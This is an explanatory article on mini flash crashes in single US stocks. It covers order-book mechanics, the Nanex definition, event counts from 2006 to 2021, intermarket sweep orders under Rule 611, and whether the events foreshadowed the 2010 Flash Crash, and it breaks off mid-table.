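# Mini flash crashes in single stocks and whether they warned of larger algorithmic market failures

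## What is a mini flash crash?

A mini flash crash is an abrupt fall or rise in the price of a single stock that lasts less than a second and a half. The usual threshold is a move of 0.8%, which is ordinary over a day but very large over a second. Many of these events begin and end before a person could respond. Market-data researchers found thousands of them in US trading records from 2006 onwards. Most came before the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the whole US stock market plunged and rebounded within half an hour.

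It is disputed whether the small events were warning signs of the large one. The question has some interest outside finance, because people handed stock trading over early to fast programs that react to one another. Those who study minor incidents with AI systems also want to know which small failures are signs of bigger ones to come. Understanding the dispute first requires knowing where a stock price comes from.

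### The order book

Traders set a stock's price through the orders they send to an exchange. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Each of these offers is a limit order, which specifies a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. It stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order specifies only a number of shares and trades immediately against the best offers in the book, whatever their prices. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the bid-ask spread is the difference between them. The price shown on a chart is usually the price of the last trade.

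Suppose the last trade took place at $100.00, the cheapest offer to sell stands at $100.02, and the buy side of the book looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Price offered by buyers | Shares wanted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.98 | 200 | 500 |
| $99.95 | 200 | 700 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 1,000 |
| $99.84 | 100 | 1,100 |
| $99.75 | 200 | 1,300 |
| $99.66 | 100 | 1,400 |
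| $99.55 | 200 | 1,600 |
| $99.43 | 100 | 1,700 |
| $99.30 | 200 | 1,900 |
| $99.14 | 100 | 2,000 |
| $98.95 | 400 | 2,400 |

A trader now sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares. The exchange's computer matches the order with the 300 shares at $100.00, then with the 200 at $99.98, and so on down the list until the last 100 shares sell for $99.14. This can all happen within milliseconds, and it leaves a record of at least eleven trades at ever lower prices, all from one order. The stock has fallen 0.86%. The seller has received an average of about $99.74 a share, about $517 less in total than if all 2,000 shares had sold at $100.00.

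Nothing has changed at the company or on the sell side of the book, where the cheapest offer is still $100.02. If the next order is a market order to buy, it trades at $100.02 and the chart shows a complete recovery in one trade. If another seller arrives first, the best remaining buyer pays $98.95 and the price drops again. Other traders may also notice the gap and place new buy orders at $99.90 or $99.95, in which case the price recovers over several trades.

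The spread takes the damage in the meantime. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, measure it as a percentage of the midpoint between bid and ask:

spread = (ask − bid) ÷ ((ask + bid) ÷ 2) × 100%

The spread in the invented order book jumps from 0.02% to 1.08%. In the real crashes that Golub and his co-authors studied, the spread on the affected exchange averaged 0.46% in the minute before and 1.32% in the minute after, so a book can stay thin well after the rapid price move ends.

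The size of the fall depends on liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. If buyers had wanted 2,000 shares at $100.00, the same order would not have moved the price.

### Who fills the book, and how many books there are

Market makers are firms that keep the book full by continuously offering both to buy and to sell. A market maker that buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.02 earns two cents a share, but risks holding stock when the price moves against it. High-frequency traders do something similar by computer. Biesenbach and Cipriani (2012) explain in *The Flash Crash, Two Years On*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog post, that these firms generally trade on both sides of the market in large volume and do not hold their positions long enough to bet on where the price is going. Their programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds.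 Traders can withdraw a limit order at any moment, so a book that looks full may not be full when a large order reaches it.

Market makers had to keep both a buy order and a sell order in the book. Until late 2010, a firm that did not want to trade could nominally meet this duty with a stub quote, a placeholder far from the market price. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, approved a ban on stub quotes, it gave the examples of an order to buy at a penny and an offer to sell at $100,000 (SEC, 2010). Nobody intends such an order to trade, but the matching software treats it like any other. Once the higher buy orders are gone, a market order to sell will trade at a penny. Since 6 December 2010, market makers have had to quote within a band around the best national quote, which is the highest buying price and lowest selling price on any US exchange.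 The original bands ran from 8% to 30%, depending on the stock and the time of day.

The phrase "any US exchange" matters because a US stock trades in many order books at once. Around 2010 there were 13 public exchanges, more than 30 dark pools (private venues that do not display their orders) and over 200 brokers that filled customers' orders in-house. Each event that Golub and colleagues examined took place on one exchange, often while other exchanges still had buyers waiting at better prices. The routing rules, and a special order type that may trade straight through one exchange's book, help explain why the order did not go to those buyers.

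### The Flash Crash and the search that followed

On 6 May 2010 US stocks had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis. By 2:00 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 1.5% since the opening. At about 2:40 prices began to fall much faster. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the futures and stock-market regulators, the main indexes lost more than 5% within five minutes and then regained more than 5% within ten. The Dow reached its low of 9,872.57 between 2:45 and 2:47. It then recovered 543 points in about a minute and a half, as the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that month, and it closed 3.2% below the previous day. Some single stocks fell much further than the indexes, including Procter & Gamble,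 which fell 36%. About one security in seven fell more than 10% below its 2:40 price, and some trades went through against placeholder "stub quotes" at a penny or at $100,000. By 3:00 p.m. most of the severely mispriced stocks were back near their earlier levels.

Nanex, a small data firm in the Chicago area, collects the price feeds of all the US stock, options and futures exchanges, timestamps every message accurately, and sells the compressed data to brokers, trading firms and individuals. Its founder, Eric Scott Hunsader, told O'Hara (2011), in *A Chat With "The Man"*, that the Flash Crash prompted the firm to search its data for odd patterns, since it already had the tools to search everything. Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, recount that Nanex then went through the sub-second trading records and found single-stock crashes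 that lasted milliseconds. Nanex published these in a 2010 blog post under the name "mini flash crashes", though some were four years old by then.

The coarse data used in academic studies help explain why nobody had remarked on mini flash crashes earlier. Hunsader complained to O'Hara that these studies used samples of one second or longer because the full data were unmanageable. He said that perhaps 25 milliseconds of a given second contain anything worth seeing, so averaging over the whole second dilutes the event by a factor of 40. If a spread widens from one cent to four for 25 milliseconds, its average over that second is still about a cent.

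Hunsader was not a neutral party. He said he had nothing against high-frequency trading as such, but he regarded much of the rapid quoting as manipulation and thought regulators had ignored the evidence he sent them. Several of the main academic studies also use data from his firm, Nanex, and he co-authored one. However, the events also appear in data from outside Nanex. Physicists at the University of Duisburg-Essen have since applied almost the same rule to the New York Stock Exchange's own trade-and-quote database, first for 2007 and 2008 and later for 2014 and 2021, and found many such events.

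### The three conditions

Under the Nanex rule, a fall counts as a mini flash crash if:

- the price ticks down at least ten times before it ticks up;
- these changes all take place within 1.5 seconds;
- the price changes by more than 0.8%.

A rise also counts as a mini flash crash if it meets the same conditions in the opposite direction. In the 2007 and 2008 data, slightly more than half of mini flash crashes were rises.

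Requiring ten ticks in the same direction filters out noise. A single trade reported at a wrong price produces only one tick each way. In ordinary trading, the price moves between bid and ask as buyers and sellers take turns, and it hardly ever moves ten times in one direction without a reversal. Ten downticks in a row mean that trades have used up the orders at successive prices in the book, as in the invented example, which just qualifies. However, Nanex counts price changes, while the Duisburg-Essen group counts trades, so a fall that took ten trades but passed through only three or four prices could qualify under the group's definition but not under Nanex's.

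In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao, Hunsader and colleagues (2012) chose events shorter than 1.5 seconds in order to look beyond typical human reaction times. They cite an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and say that in many activities the fastest a person can notice something and act on it is about a second. The 1.5-second limit makes human intervention during the event unlikely, but it doesn't mean that machines alone caused the event, since a person can send the one large order that starts it.

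Golub and colleagues found an average spread across all exchanges of 0.24% in the minute before an event, so the 0.8% threshold is more than three times the move that trades alternating between bid and ask could produce. The exact figure is a convention, and nothing suggests a natural boundary there. In the 2007 and 2008 data, the average fall was 1.39% and the average rise 1.53%, and fewer than 2% of events of either kind exceeded 5%. The rule sets no upper limit, so it counts a 0.9% dip in a bank stock as the same kind of event as the fall in BATS shares on 23 March 2012. When BATS, an exchange operator, listed its own shares, they went from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and the company withdrew them from trading the same day.

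### Goldman Sachs, 7 October 2008

Golub and colleagues illustrate mini flash crashes with a more typical case, on the New York Stock Exchange three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Goldman Sachs was trading at roughly $118. In less than 400 milliseconds, 58 trades lowered the price by $1.89, or 1.6%, and it then immediately returned to its previous level. The trades totaled 86,000 shares, worth about $10 million. All but the first were tagged as intermarket sweep orders, the order type mentioned above.

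The event easily passes the Nanex test, with twice the required fall in about a quarter of the permitted time. Across the four turbulent months that Golub and colleagues studied (September to November 2008 and May 2010), the average event lasted 413 milliseconds and involved 19 trades and some 14,400 shares. The Goldman sale was about six times the usual size, yet the price moved less than the average of 2.45%. An investor who checked the stock a second before and a second after would have noticed nothing, but one whose market order to sell arrived at the bottom would have lost nearly two dollars a share.

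In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, the first of the Duisburg-Essen studies, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) counted 124 mini flash crashes in Goldman Sachs stock during 2008 and only nine in Apple's. They compared typical snapshots of the two order books and found many empty price levels in Goldman's, while Apple's was densely filled. The same market order would therefore push Goldman's price further, and a trader would have had to sell a very large and costly amount of Apple stock to cause a mini flash crash.

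### Recovery, and rival definitions

Goldman's price came back, and most descriptions treat this as part of the phenomenon. Laly and Petitjean (2019), in *Mini Flash Crashes*, for instance, define the event as an extreme movement followed by a return to or near the initial price, which draws a V on the chart. But the Nanex rule contains no such condition, and the price often does not come back. Braun and colleagues measured this with a recovery rate:

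η = (P_end − P_n) ÷ (P_end − P_start)

Here P_start is the price at the beginning of the event, P_end the extreme it reached, and P_n the price n trades later. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. In the invented book, where the price fell from $100.00 to $99.14, a trade at $99.57 gives 0.5, while a further drop to $98.95 gives −0.22. They followed each event for 100 trades. About a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade, as one would expect if the other side of the book had never moved. But fewer than 40% recovered completely, and about 30% recovered less than a fifth of the change. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found a broadly similar mixture in 2014 and 2021, and found that whether a price would return was settled within the first 50 to 100 trades. Some of the events the rule picks out may therefore be more like quick moves to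 a new price than malfunctions.

Physicists call a mini flash crash an "ultrafast extreme event", as in the title of that last study. They normally define it by the Nanex conditions, sometimes with a longer time limit. Braun and colleagues allowed two seconds because their data recorded only whole seconds. The choice matters little. When Henrichs and colleagues raised the limit from 1.5 to two seconds, the number of events grew by 11% in 2014 and 7% in 2021. Laly and Petitjean used 2.5 seconds because they considered the original limit too strict. Their example is a security with the ticker AMJ, which on 11 October 2011 fell from $34.90 to $32.61 and recovered, all in just under four seconds. Nanex had called this the best example of a mini flash crash.

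A different definition, the "extreme price movement", divides the trading day into ten-second intervals and keeps those with the largest price changes. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues used it in a 2018 study. Henrichs and colleagues give the cut-off as the 99.9th percentile, Laly and Petitjean as the 99.99th. A trading day of six and a half hours has 2,340 such intervals, so the first figure yields about two events per stock per day and the second about one every four days. Ten seconds is long enough for a person to take part. The definition does not require a run of ticks, and the size that counts as extreme depends on the sample. The two definitions can pick out different events in the same stocks, so Desagre, Laly and colleagues applied both to 74 Nasdaq stocks in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (2019).

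This difference affects whether a count of mini flash crashes can serve as a warning. A percentile fixes the share of events that count as extreme, so if it is applied separately to a calm year and a turbulent one, it finds the same proportion in both. The Nanex rule uses a fixed threshold of 0.8%, so its count can rise and fall, and a rise could in principle signal trouble. But the count also rises whenever prices in general swing more widely, because moves of 0.8% are then more common.

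## How many were there before and after May 2010?

Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 mini flash crashes in US stocks between 3 January 2006 and 3 February 2011. The markets were open on about 1,280 days in that period, so the average was roughly 14 a day. In their preprint they describe the rate as "more than one per trading day", which is true but greatly understates it.

The average conceals enormous differences between years. Nanex published yearly totals in November 2010, and Golub and colleagues later gave monthly figures for the four months they studied:

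| Period | Falls | Rises | Total | Per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 254 | 208 | 462 | 2 |
| 2007 | 2,576 | 2,456 | 5,032 | 20 |
| 2008 | 4,065 | 4,354 | 8,419 | 33 |
| September 2008 alone | 531 | 527 | 1,058 | 50 |
| October 2008 alone | 1,210 | 1,709 | 2,919 | 127 |
| November 2008 alone | 335 | 337 | 672 | 35 |
| 2009 | 1,462 | 1,253 | 2,715 | 11 |
| 2010, to November | 1,041 | 777 | 1,818 | 8 |
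| May 2010 alone | 304 | 187 | 491 | 25 |
| 1 January to 3 February 2011 | – | – | 139 | 6 |

The last row is from a news report on Nanex's figures. *Millisecond mayhem* (2011), a post on the blog Physics of Finance, quotes that report and the same totals for 2009 and 2010.

These figures all seem to come from a single list. The yearly totals and the 139 events of early 2011 add up to 18,585, only 65 more than the 18,520 that Johnson and colleagues found, and Nanex's founder was one of their co-authors. Golub and colleagues say their own 5,140 events were 27.75% of all those reported for 2006 to 2011, which matches a total of 18,520. The agreement between the studies is therefore no evidence that the list is right.

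Nanex's list probably contains many errors. In a 2011 study, Golub and Keane checked its events one by one against trade records from another supplier. Only about half met all three conditions, and events most often failed the requirement of ten price changes. A strict count for 2006 to 2010 might therefore be nearer 10,000 than 18,000. If the errors are spread evenly over the years, the pattern in the table still holds.

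Almost three quarters of the events took place in 2007 and 2008, and about one in six in October 2008 alone, the month after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Although stocks fell sharply that month, sudden rises outnumbered sudden falls by 1,709 to 1,210.

May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, had 491 events, only a little above the monthly average of 419 for 2007 and 2008 when September to November 2008 are left out. That was high for 2010, however, and the events were more severe than the earlier ones. The average price change was 4.12%, against 2.14% to 2.69% in September to November 2008, and 62% of the events were falls. The counts don't reflect severity because they give a 1% dip and a 30% plunge the same weight.

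### Banks and other stocks

Braun and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's database instead of Nanex's and found 5,529 events among the 478 companies that stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, throughout 2007 and 2008. Their count confirms that mini flash crashes were common in those years and surged in September and October 2008.

Financial companies made up 16% of the sample and had 46% of the events, an average of 33 each over the two years. Energy companies averaged 14, technology companies seven and makers of everyday consumer goods three. Within the financial and utilities sectors, the events were concentrated in a few stocks. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had 717, about one in eight of all the events in the sample. Utilities averaged under ten, but Braun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 42, which is possible only if a single company had well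 over half of the sector's 315 events. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions.

A total for the whole market can therefore double because of trouble at a handful of companies. The same disturbance can also be counted several times. Braun and colleagues found that 1,015 of their events, or 18%, occurred in the same second as at least one other. In the most extreme case, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, they recorded eight falls within one second in the stocks of six energy companies. Three of the eight were in Valero Energy, an oil refiner, because its price dropped on three exchanges at once.

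### Counts after the Flash Crash

Nanex's yearly totals stop in 2010, and its later figures are harder to use. Fortune's *After Sandy, a flurry of stock market micro flash crashes* (2012) gives some daily counts. Nanex recorded 299 events on 1 August 2012, when a computer fault at the trading firm Knight Capital caused millions of mistaken trades, and 221 on 31 October, when the market reopened after Hurricane Sandy. Two days later there were 82. An ordinary day had fewer than 50, and the article said the number had been "rising for a while".

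The article doesn't give the rule used for these counts, so it is unclear whether the rise was real. The January 2011 rate of six a day would also count as "fewer than 50". If Nanex kept its old rule, the two exceptional days of 2012 were still well above the October 2008 average of 127.

Laly and Petitjean used a list of 332 events that Nanex published between May 2011 and September 2014. That is fewer than Nanex counted on those two days of 2012, so the list must be a selection. It probably favors the more dramatic cases, since the average price change was 10.41%, compared with 2.45% in the four months that Golub and colleagues studied. The list also includes 13 events that took longer than four and a half seconds. It can't be used to measure frequency, and comparing the 332 with the 18,520 would wrongly suggest that mini flash crashes had almost disappeared.

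The list does offer some evidence on what the events looked like. Laly and Petitjean kept the 192 that fitted their limit of 2.5 seconds. Of these, 163 were in stocks, 18 in exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a stock) and 11 in futures. In their abstract they write that falls were smaller than rises and lasted longer, but their tables have it the other way round:

| | Falls | Rises |
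|---|---|---|
| Average price change | 13.18% | 5.57% |
| Average duration | 716 milliseconds | 957 milliseconds |

Their regressions agree with the tables, so the abstract is presumably a slip. But the difference in size depends on how they treated outliers. They excluded every price change above 100%, which removed eight rises and no falls, since a price can't fall by more than 100%. Including those eight at just 100% each would lift the average rise to almost 16%, above the average fall. The difference in duration doesn't have this problem, because the duration figures include the eight rises.

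Henrichs and colleagues provide much better evidence on frequency. They applied the Nanex conditions to 100 of the most liquid US stocks in 2014 and again in 2021, with 81 stocks in both samples. They found 526 events in 2014, including 282 falls, and never more than 33 in a day. In 2021 they found 1,461 events, including 811 falls.

Almost a third of the events in 2021 happened in American Airlines stock on 28 January. The stock had 444 of that day's 492 events, more than one for every minute of the regular trading session. Henrichs and colleagues attribute this to a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, they may all have to buy at once, which drives it higher still. Without American Airlines on that day, the total for 2021 drops to 1,017, which is still nearly twice the figure for 2014.

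### Spain, Italy and Britain

Mini flash crashes also occur outside the United States. Desagre and colleagues cite Félez-Viñas, who counted 2,105 in Spain and 947 in Italy between November 2012 and April 2013 among the stocks in each country's main index. That is about 17 a day in Spain and eight in Italy (Desagre and colleagues swap the two rates).

The Spanish index has only 35 stocks, so a typical stock in it had a mini flash crash every second day. A company in the sample of Braun and colleagues had one about every 44 trading days, even though their period included the worst of the financial crisis. Félez-Viñas's rule probably explains much of this gap. As Laly and Petitjean describe it, the price had to change by at least 0.8% within two seconds and then recover almost completely within 300 seconds. The recovery condition should make events rarer, but she did not require ten ticks in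 one direction, so a single trade at a distant price could qualify.

The count can depend heavily on the definition. In a British study, Aquilina and colleagues also used the term "mini flash crashes" and found 40 in UK stocks between January 2014 and June 2015. They included falls and rises lasting up to ten minutes, which should have produced more events. But each move also had to exceed three times the stock's recent normal variation, reverse by at least half within 30 minutes and come with exceptionally heavy trading. Desagre and colleagues preferred to call these events flash crashes, because most mini flash crashes are over in a second or two.

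### A longer series that points down

The counts described so far all start in 2006 or later. Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, start in 1993, so they can compare the era of fast electronic trading with the years before it. They looked for "breakdowns", extreme falls in a stock's price that reverse before the end of the trading day, and "breakups", extreme rises that do the same. They used the best national quotes for all the stocks in two standard academic databases.

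The average daily frequency of breakdowns was 1.03% from 1993 to 2013, but only 0.34% from 2010 to 2013. If this is the share of stocks that break down on a given day, a market of 5,000 stocks would have had about 50 breakdowns a day over the whole period and 17 a day from 2010 to 2013. Breakups were as common as breakdowns. Both became significantly rarer after Regulation National Market System, a set of SEC rules that took effect in 2007 and require exchanges to respect the best prices shown on other exchanges.

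This seems to contradict Nanex's list, which shows an elevenfold rise in events between 2006 and 2007. Golub and colleagues even blame mini flash crashes on the same regulation.

The level of Gao and Mizrach's series is less certain than its direction. In a working version, *Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities* (2013), they gave an average of 0.64% for 1993 to 2011. The two years added in the later version cannot explain its average of 1.03%, because the rate in 2012 and 2013 would have had to be more than ten times the 0.34% they report for 2010 to 2013. They must have changed the definition or the data. In both versions, however, breakdowns became significantly rarer after the regulation, and the most recent years were below the average.

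### Why the counts disagree

The counts are easier to compare once they are in the same unit, such as the number of events per 100 stocks per trading day:

| Count | Stocks and period | What qualifies | Events | Per 100 stocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 478 large US companies, 2007–2008 | 0.8% in ten trades, within two seconds | 5,529 | 2.3 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 liquid US stocks, 2014 | 0.8% in ten trades, within 1.5 seconds | 526 | 2.1 |
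| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 liquid US stocks, 2021 | the same | 1,461 | 5.8 |
| The same, without American Airlines on 28 January | | the same | 1,017 | 4.0 |
| Félez-Viñas | 35 Spanish stocks, 2012–2013 | 0.8% within two seconds, then recovery | 2,105 | 49 |
| Félez-Viñas | 40 Italian stocks, 2012–2013 | the same | 947 | 19 |
| Brogaard and colleagues | 40 large US stocks, 2008–2009 | the largest 0.1% of ten-second moves | 45,200 | 224 |
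| Gao and Mizrach | all US stocks, 1993–2013 | an extreme fall that reverses the same day | – | 1.03 |
| Gao and Mizrach | all US stocks, 2010–2013 | the same | – | 0.34 |

The highest rate in the table, Brogaard and colleagues' 224, results almost entirely from their percentile cut-off, which yields about two events per stock per day whatever the market is doing. Desagre and colleagues report that these moves had a median size of 0.436%, so most would have been too small to count under the Nanex rule.

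Gao and Mizrach's series can fall while Nanex's rises mainly because only Nanex's requires the price to move very fast. A stock that sinks over an hour and recovers by the close can be a breakdown, but it is too slow to be a mini flash crash. A stock that drops 1% in half a second and stays there is a mini flash crash, but the lack of a recovery means it isn't a breakdown. Braun and colleagues found that most mini flash crashes did not recover fully within 100 trades. Slow collapses quite possibly became rarer after 2007 while very fast ones became more common. The exact time limit matters much less, since few events last between 1.5 and two seconds.

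The choice of stocks can raise or lower the count. A thinly traded stock has gaps in its order book, which make large jumps easier. But it may not trade even ten times in an hour, and the Nanex rule requires ten price changes within 1.5 seconds. This may be why large companies account for so many of the events. For 2007 and 2008, Braun and colleagues found 5,529 events in fewer than 500 companies, while Nanex found 13,451 in the entire market. The comparison is rough, because Braun and colleagues required ten trades rather than ten price changes.

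The price of a share also affects how easily it meets the Nanex rule. Exchanges quote most US stocks in cents. Ten downticks of one cent take a $10 stock down by 1%, which passes the 0.8% test, but they take a $100 stock down by only 0.1%. The $100 stock must fall by 80 cents to qualify. Below $12.50, any run of ten downticks meets the size condition. Bank shares lost much of their value during 2008, which made the rule easier for them to satisfy. This could explain part of the surge in bank stocks. Golub and Keane did find a cluster of events in shares that cost between $10 and $25.

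The timestamps also differ in precision. Golub and colleagues used a version of Nanex's data that was accurate to 25 milliseconds. Braun and colleagues had only whole seconds, so they spaced the trades evenly within each second. A burst of 20 trades in five milliseconds then looks as if it took most of a second. This distorts the measured duration of an event but should rarely change whether it is counted, because the time limit matters so little.

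The most important influence is probably volatility, meaning how widely prices swing in general. A common approximation for large price moves is a power law:

P(move > x) ∝ (σ ÷ x)^α

Here σ is the volatility, x is the threshold and α describes how quickly moves become rarer as they get larger. Economists often find an α of about 3 for stock returns. With that value, if volatility doubles and the threshold stays at 0.8%, the number of moves above the threshold rises by a factor of 2³, or eight. The formula is only a rough guide, because Johnson and colleagues found that a power law fits badly once they include events shorter than a second.

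Even so, it gives a sense of how much volatility could explain. Nanex counted 18 times as many events in 2008 as in 2006. To explain that increase, volatility would have had to rise by a factor of 2.6, which is plausible for the year in which Lehman collapsed. The elevenfold increase from 2006 to 2007 would require a factor of 2.2, but volatility did not double in 2007, although it did rise. Something else probably changed that year, either in how stocks traded or in the data.

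### The trend

Most of the recorded mini flash crashes came before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, and about 90% of Johnson and colleagues' events happened before 2010. Their data cover more than four years before the Flash Crash and only nine months after it, so a majority would have come before it even at a constant rate. The daily rate also fell, from 33 in 2008 to 11 in 2009 and about eight in 2010, but most of that decline came before the Flash Crash and the rule changes that followed it.

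The later record is much less clear because the Nanex list, which covered all US stocks, has no comparable published successor. The closest comparison of the periods before and after May 2010 is between Braun and colleagues and Henrichs and colleagues, who belong to the same research group and used almost the same rule. With a two-second limit in both studies, the rate per 100 stocks per day was 2.3 in 2007 and 2008, 2.3 in 2014 (585 events) and 6.2 in 2021 (1,564 events).

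This comparison has two weaknesses that bias it in opposite directions. Henrichs and colleagues chose especially liquid stocks, which should have fewer events than the S&P 500 as a whole. But they also included trading before the market opens and after it closes, when order books are thin. Many of their events came just after the regular session's 9:30 a.m. start or 4:00 p.m. end, so a count restricted to regular hours would be lower.

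Two separate years also can't establish a trend. The 2021 figure might reflect that January's frantic trading more than any lasting change, although the rate is still well above 2014's when American Airlines' worst day is excluded. Gao and Mizrach's lower figure for 2010 to 2013 does not conflict with these figures, because it covers earlier years and slower events.

The evidence supports a peak in mini flash crashes in late 2008 and a steep fall by 2010. It does not support claims that they disappeared after the Flash Crash or have become steadily more common since. A better answer would require counting them each year in one fixed set of stocks, during regular hours only, with a threshold adjusted for each stock's volatility.

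## What set them off?

Golub and colleagues blame mini flash crashes on a gap in US trading rules. Rule 611 of Regulation National Market System forbids exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. But as the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains, the rule protects only the best price on each exchange. Orders waiting behind that price are unprotected, even if they are better than anything the exchange making the trade can offer.

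Physicists at Duisburg-Essen examined similar events and first attributed them to large orders, then to gaps in the order book. Both can contribute to the same event, as can a rule that lets a large order stay in a thin book.

### How a sweep order empties one book

Rule 611 has nine exceptions, and two of the most important concern intermarket sweep orders. A sweep order is a limit order with a tag that allows an exchange to fill it at once, without checking prices elsewhere. The sender must at the same time send orders to every other exchange whose best price is better, each large enough to take all the shares displayed at that price. A trader might use a sweep order to reach a large block of shares at a slightly worse price before it disappears.

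Suppose a stock trades on two exchanges, and their buyers have placed these orders (again, the numbers are invented):

| Exchange A: price | Shares wanted | Exchange B: price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 200 | $50.00 | 200 |
| $49.90 | 100 | $49.99 | 500 |
| $49.80 | 100 | $49.98 | 600 |
| $49.70 | 100 | $49.97 | 400 |
| $49.60 | 100 | $49.96 | 300 |
| $49.50 | 200 | $49.95 | 500 |

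A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares sends Exchange A a sweep order for 800, with a limit price of $49.50, and Exchange B another for 200, with a limit price of $50.00. The order to B takes everything displayed at B's best price, which satisfies Rule 611. The order to A then trades with every bid in the column, and its last 200 shares sell for $49.50.

The price on Exchange A has fallen by 1%, while buyers on Exchange B still want 500 shares at $49.99. The seller receives $49,800, but would have received $49,993 by sending 200 shares to A and 800 to B, and the price would have fallen by only two cents. This example has too few price levels to count as a mini flash crash, but a similar order book with more levels would produce one.

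The same thing can happen without a sweep order. Suppose the 200 shares at $50.00 on Exchange A are already gone, and someone sends A an ordinary order to sell 800. Exchange A no longer has the best price, so it routes 200 shares to B to take the $50.00 bid. A may then fill the other 600 from its own book, down to $49.50, even though B still has buyers at $49.99.

### What the trade tags show

Golub and colleagues could look for both patterns because the trade records show which trades came from sweep orders. They put an event in the sweep-order group if all its trades carried the tag, apart from any opening trades at prices within the previous second's best quotes. In the automatic-routing group, the trades had ordinary tags and came after other trades had used up the best national quote on every exchange showing it. Their 5,140 events from four turbulent months divided as follows:

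| How the event began | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep orders | 3,488 | 67.85% |
| Automatic routing | 238 | 4.64% |
| Unclassified | 1,414 | 27.51% |

Sweep orders accounted for between 66% and 77% of events in each of the four months. In the average event, 87% of the trades were tagged as sweep orders. A study by Wood, Upson and McInish found that sweep orders made up 32% of trading volume on the day of the Flash Crash. The 87% is a share of trades and the 32% a share of volume, but sweep orders were far more common in mini flash crashes than in trading generally.

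This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. During regular hours, an exchange cannot lawfully fill orders far below another exchange's best bid unless an exception applies, and the sweep order is the obvious exception for a trader who wants to sell quickly. If a price collapses on one exchange but not on others, most of the trades will be tagged as sweep orders, whatever started the collapse.

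The classification also doesn't require all the sweep orders to come from one trader. If 20 programs each reacted to a falling price with a small sweep order, the event would be classified the same way as one big sale. This is close to the explanation Johnson and colleagues prefer, in which many programs crowd into the same trade. Several traders may also have taken part in the unclassified events, since many of these presumably mixed tagged and ordinary trades. Trades in other unclassified events may have relied on a different exception, which allows any price that would have been permissible at some moment in the previous second. Some unclassified events may be errors in Nanex's list.

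Calling Rule 611 itself the cause is also odd. Without it, the trader in the example could have sent all 1,000 shares to Exchange A, and the price there would have fallen further. The rule falls short only when compared with a stricter one that protects every price level. Golub and colleagues consider such a rule and concede that it would be extremely costly and complex. Traders might also cancel the deeper orders before a routed order could reach them.

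The timing gives their argument some support, since Regulation National Market System took effect in the same year as the elevenfold rise that Nanex found. But all four months in their study come after the change, so they can't compare them with an earlier period. The slower breakdowns that Gao and Mizrach studied also became rarer after the regulation took effect.

### Vanishing quotes

Mini flash crashes left the market in worse condition, at least briefly. Golub and colleagues found that the spread between the best national bid and offer averaged 0.24% in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after. On the affected exchange, the average number of shares buyers wanted at the best bid fell 27%, from 1,197 to 870. They report the drop as 37.5%, apparently because they divided by 870 instead of 1,197.

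Prices on different exchanges also diverged. The national best bid is normally below the best offer, but the bid equaled or exceeded the offer in 8% of quotes in the minute before an event. This share jumped to 24% right after the event, then returned to about 8%.

We can infer little about the cause from this damage. A more suggestive finding is that in 1,953 events, or 37.99%, the best displayed quote disappeared without anyone trading against it. Golub and colleagues call this "fleeting liquidity" and infer that traders canceled these orders faster than the public data feed could report. A market order sent to trade at the displayed price would then have been filled at worse prices further down the book.

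However, some of the vanished quotes may be artifacts of the data. Fast traders can react to a new quote within two or three milliseconds, too quickly for the study's 25-millisecond timestamps to capture. Quotes and trades also reach the public through separate feeds. If one feed lagged slightly behind the other, a quote that someone traded against could look as if its owner had withdrawn it.

Quotes vanished more often in events that were very fast and involved few shares, but these characteristics were poor predictors. The regression had a "classification precision" of 54.8%. If that means the percentage of events it classified correctly, always guessing that no quote had vanished would have done better, at 62%. Since quotes did not vanish in most events, a mini flash crash can evidently happen without it.

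### Did high-frequency traders do it?

Golub and colleagues "speculate" that high-frequency traders were probably responsible, but their data do not show who traded. They rule out ordinary investors because only brokers, and traders with special access through a broker, can send sweep orders. They argue that the speed and size of the price changes point to high-frequency traders.

The argument doesn't fully account for brokers. A pension fund that wants to sell shares may give the order to a broker, whose program then sends the sweep orders. The speed of the trades isn't conclusive either, since the 58 trades in the Goldman Sachs crash could have come from a single decision to sell. Answering the question requires data that identify the traders, which a few later studies had.

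Braun and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that most mini flash crashes "are not primarily due to High Frequency Trading". They reasoned that if the best bid falls in many small steps within milliseconds, many small orders must be responsible, and only programs can send them that fast. But if it falls in one leap, the cause must be a large market order, which a person could have sent. For each event, they therefore looked up the largest single change in the best bid (for falls) or the best ask (for rises):

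| Largest single change in the best quote | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|
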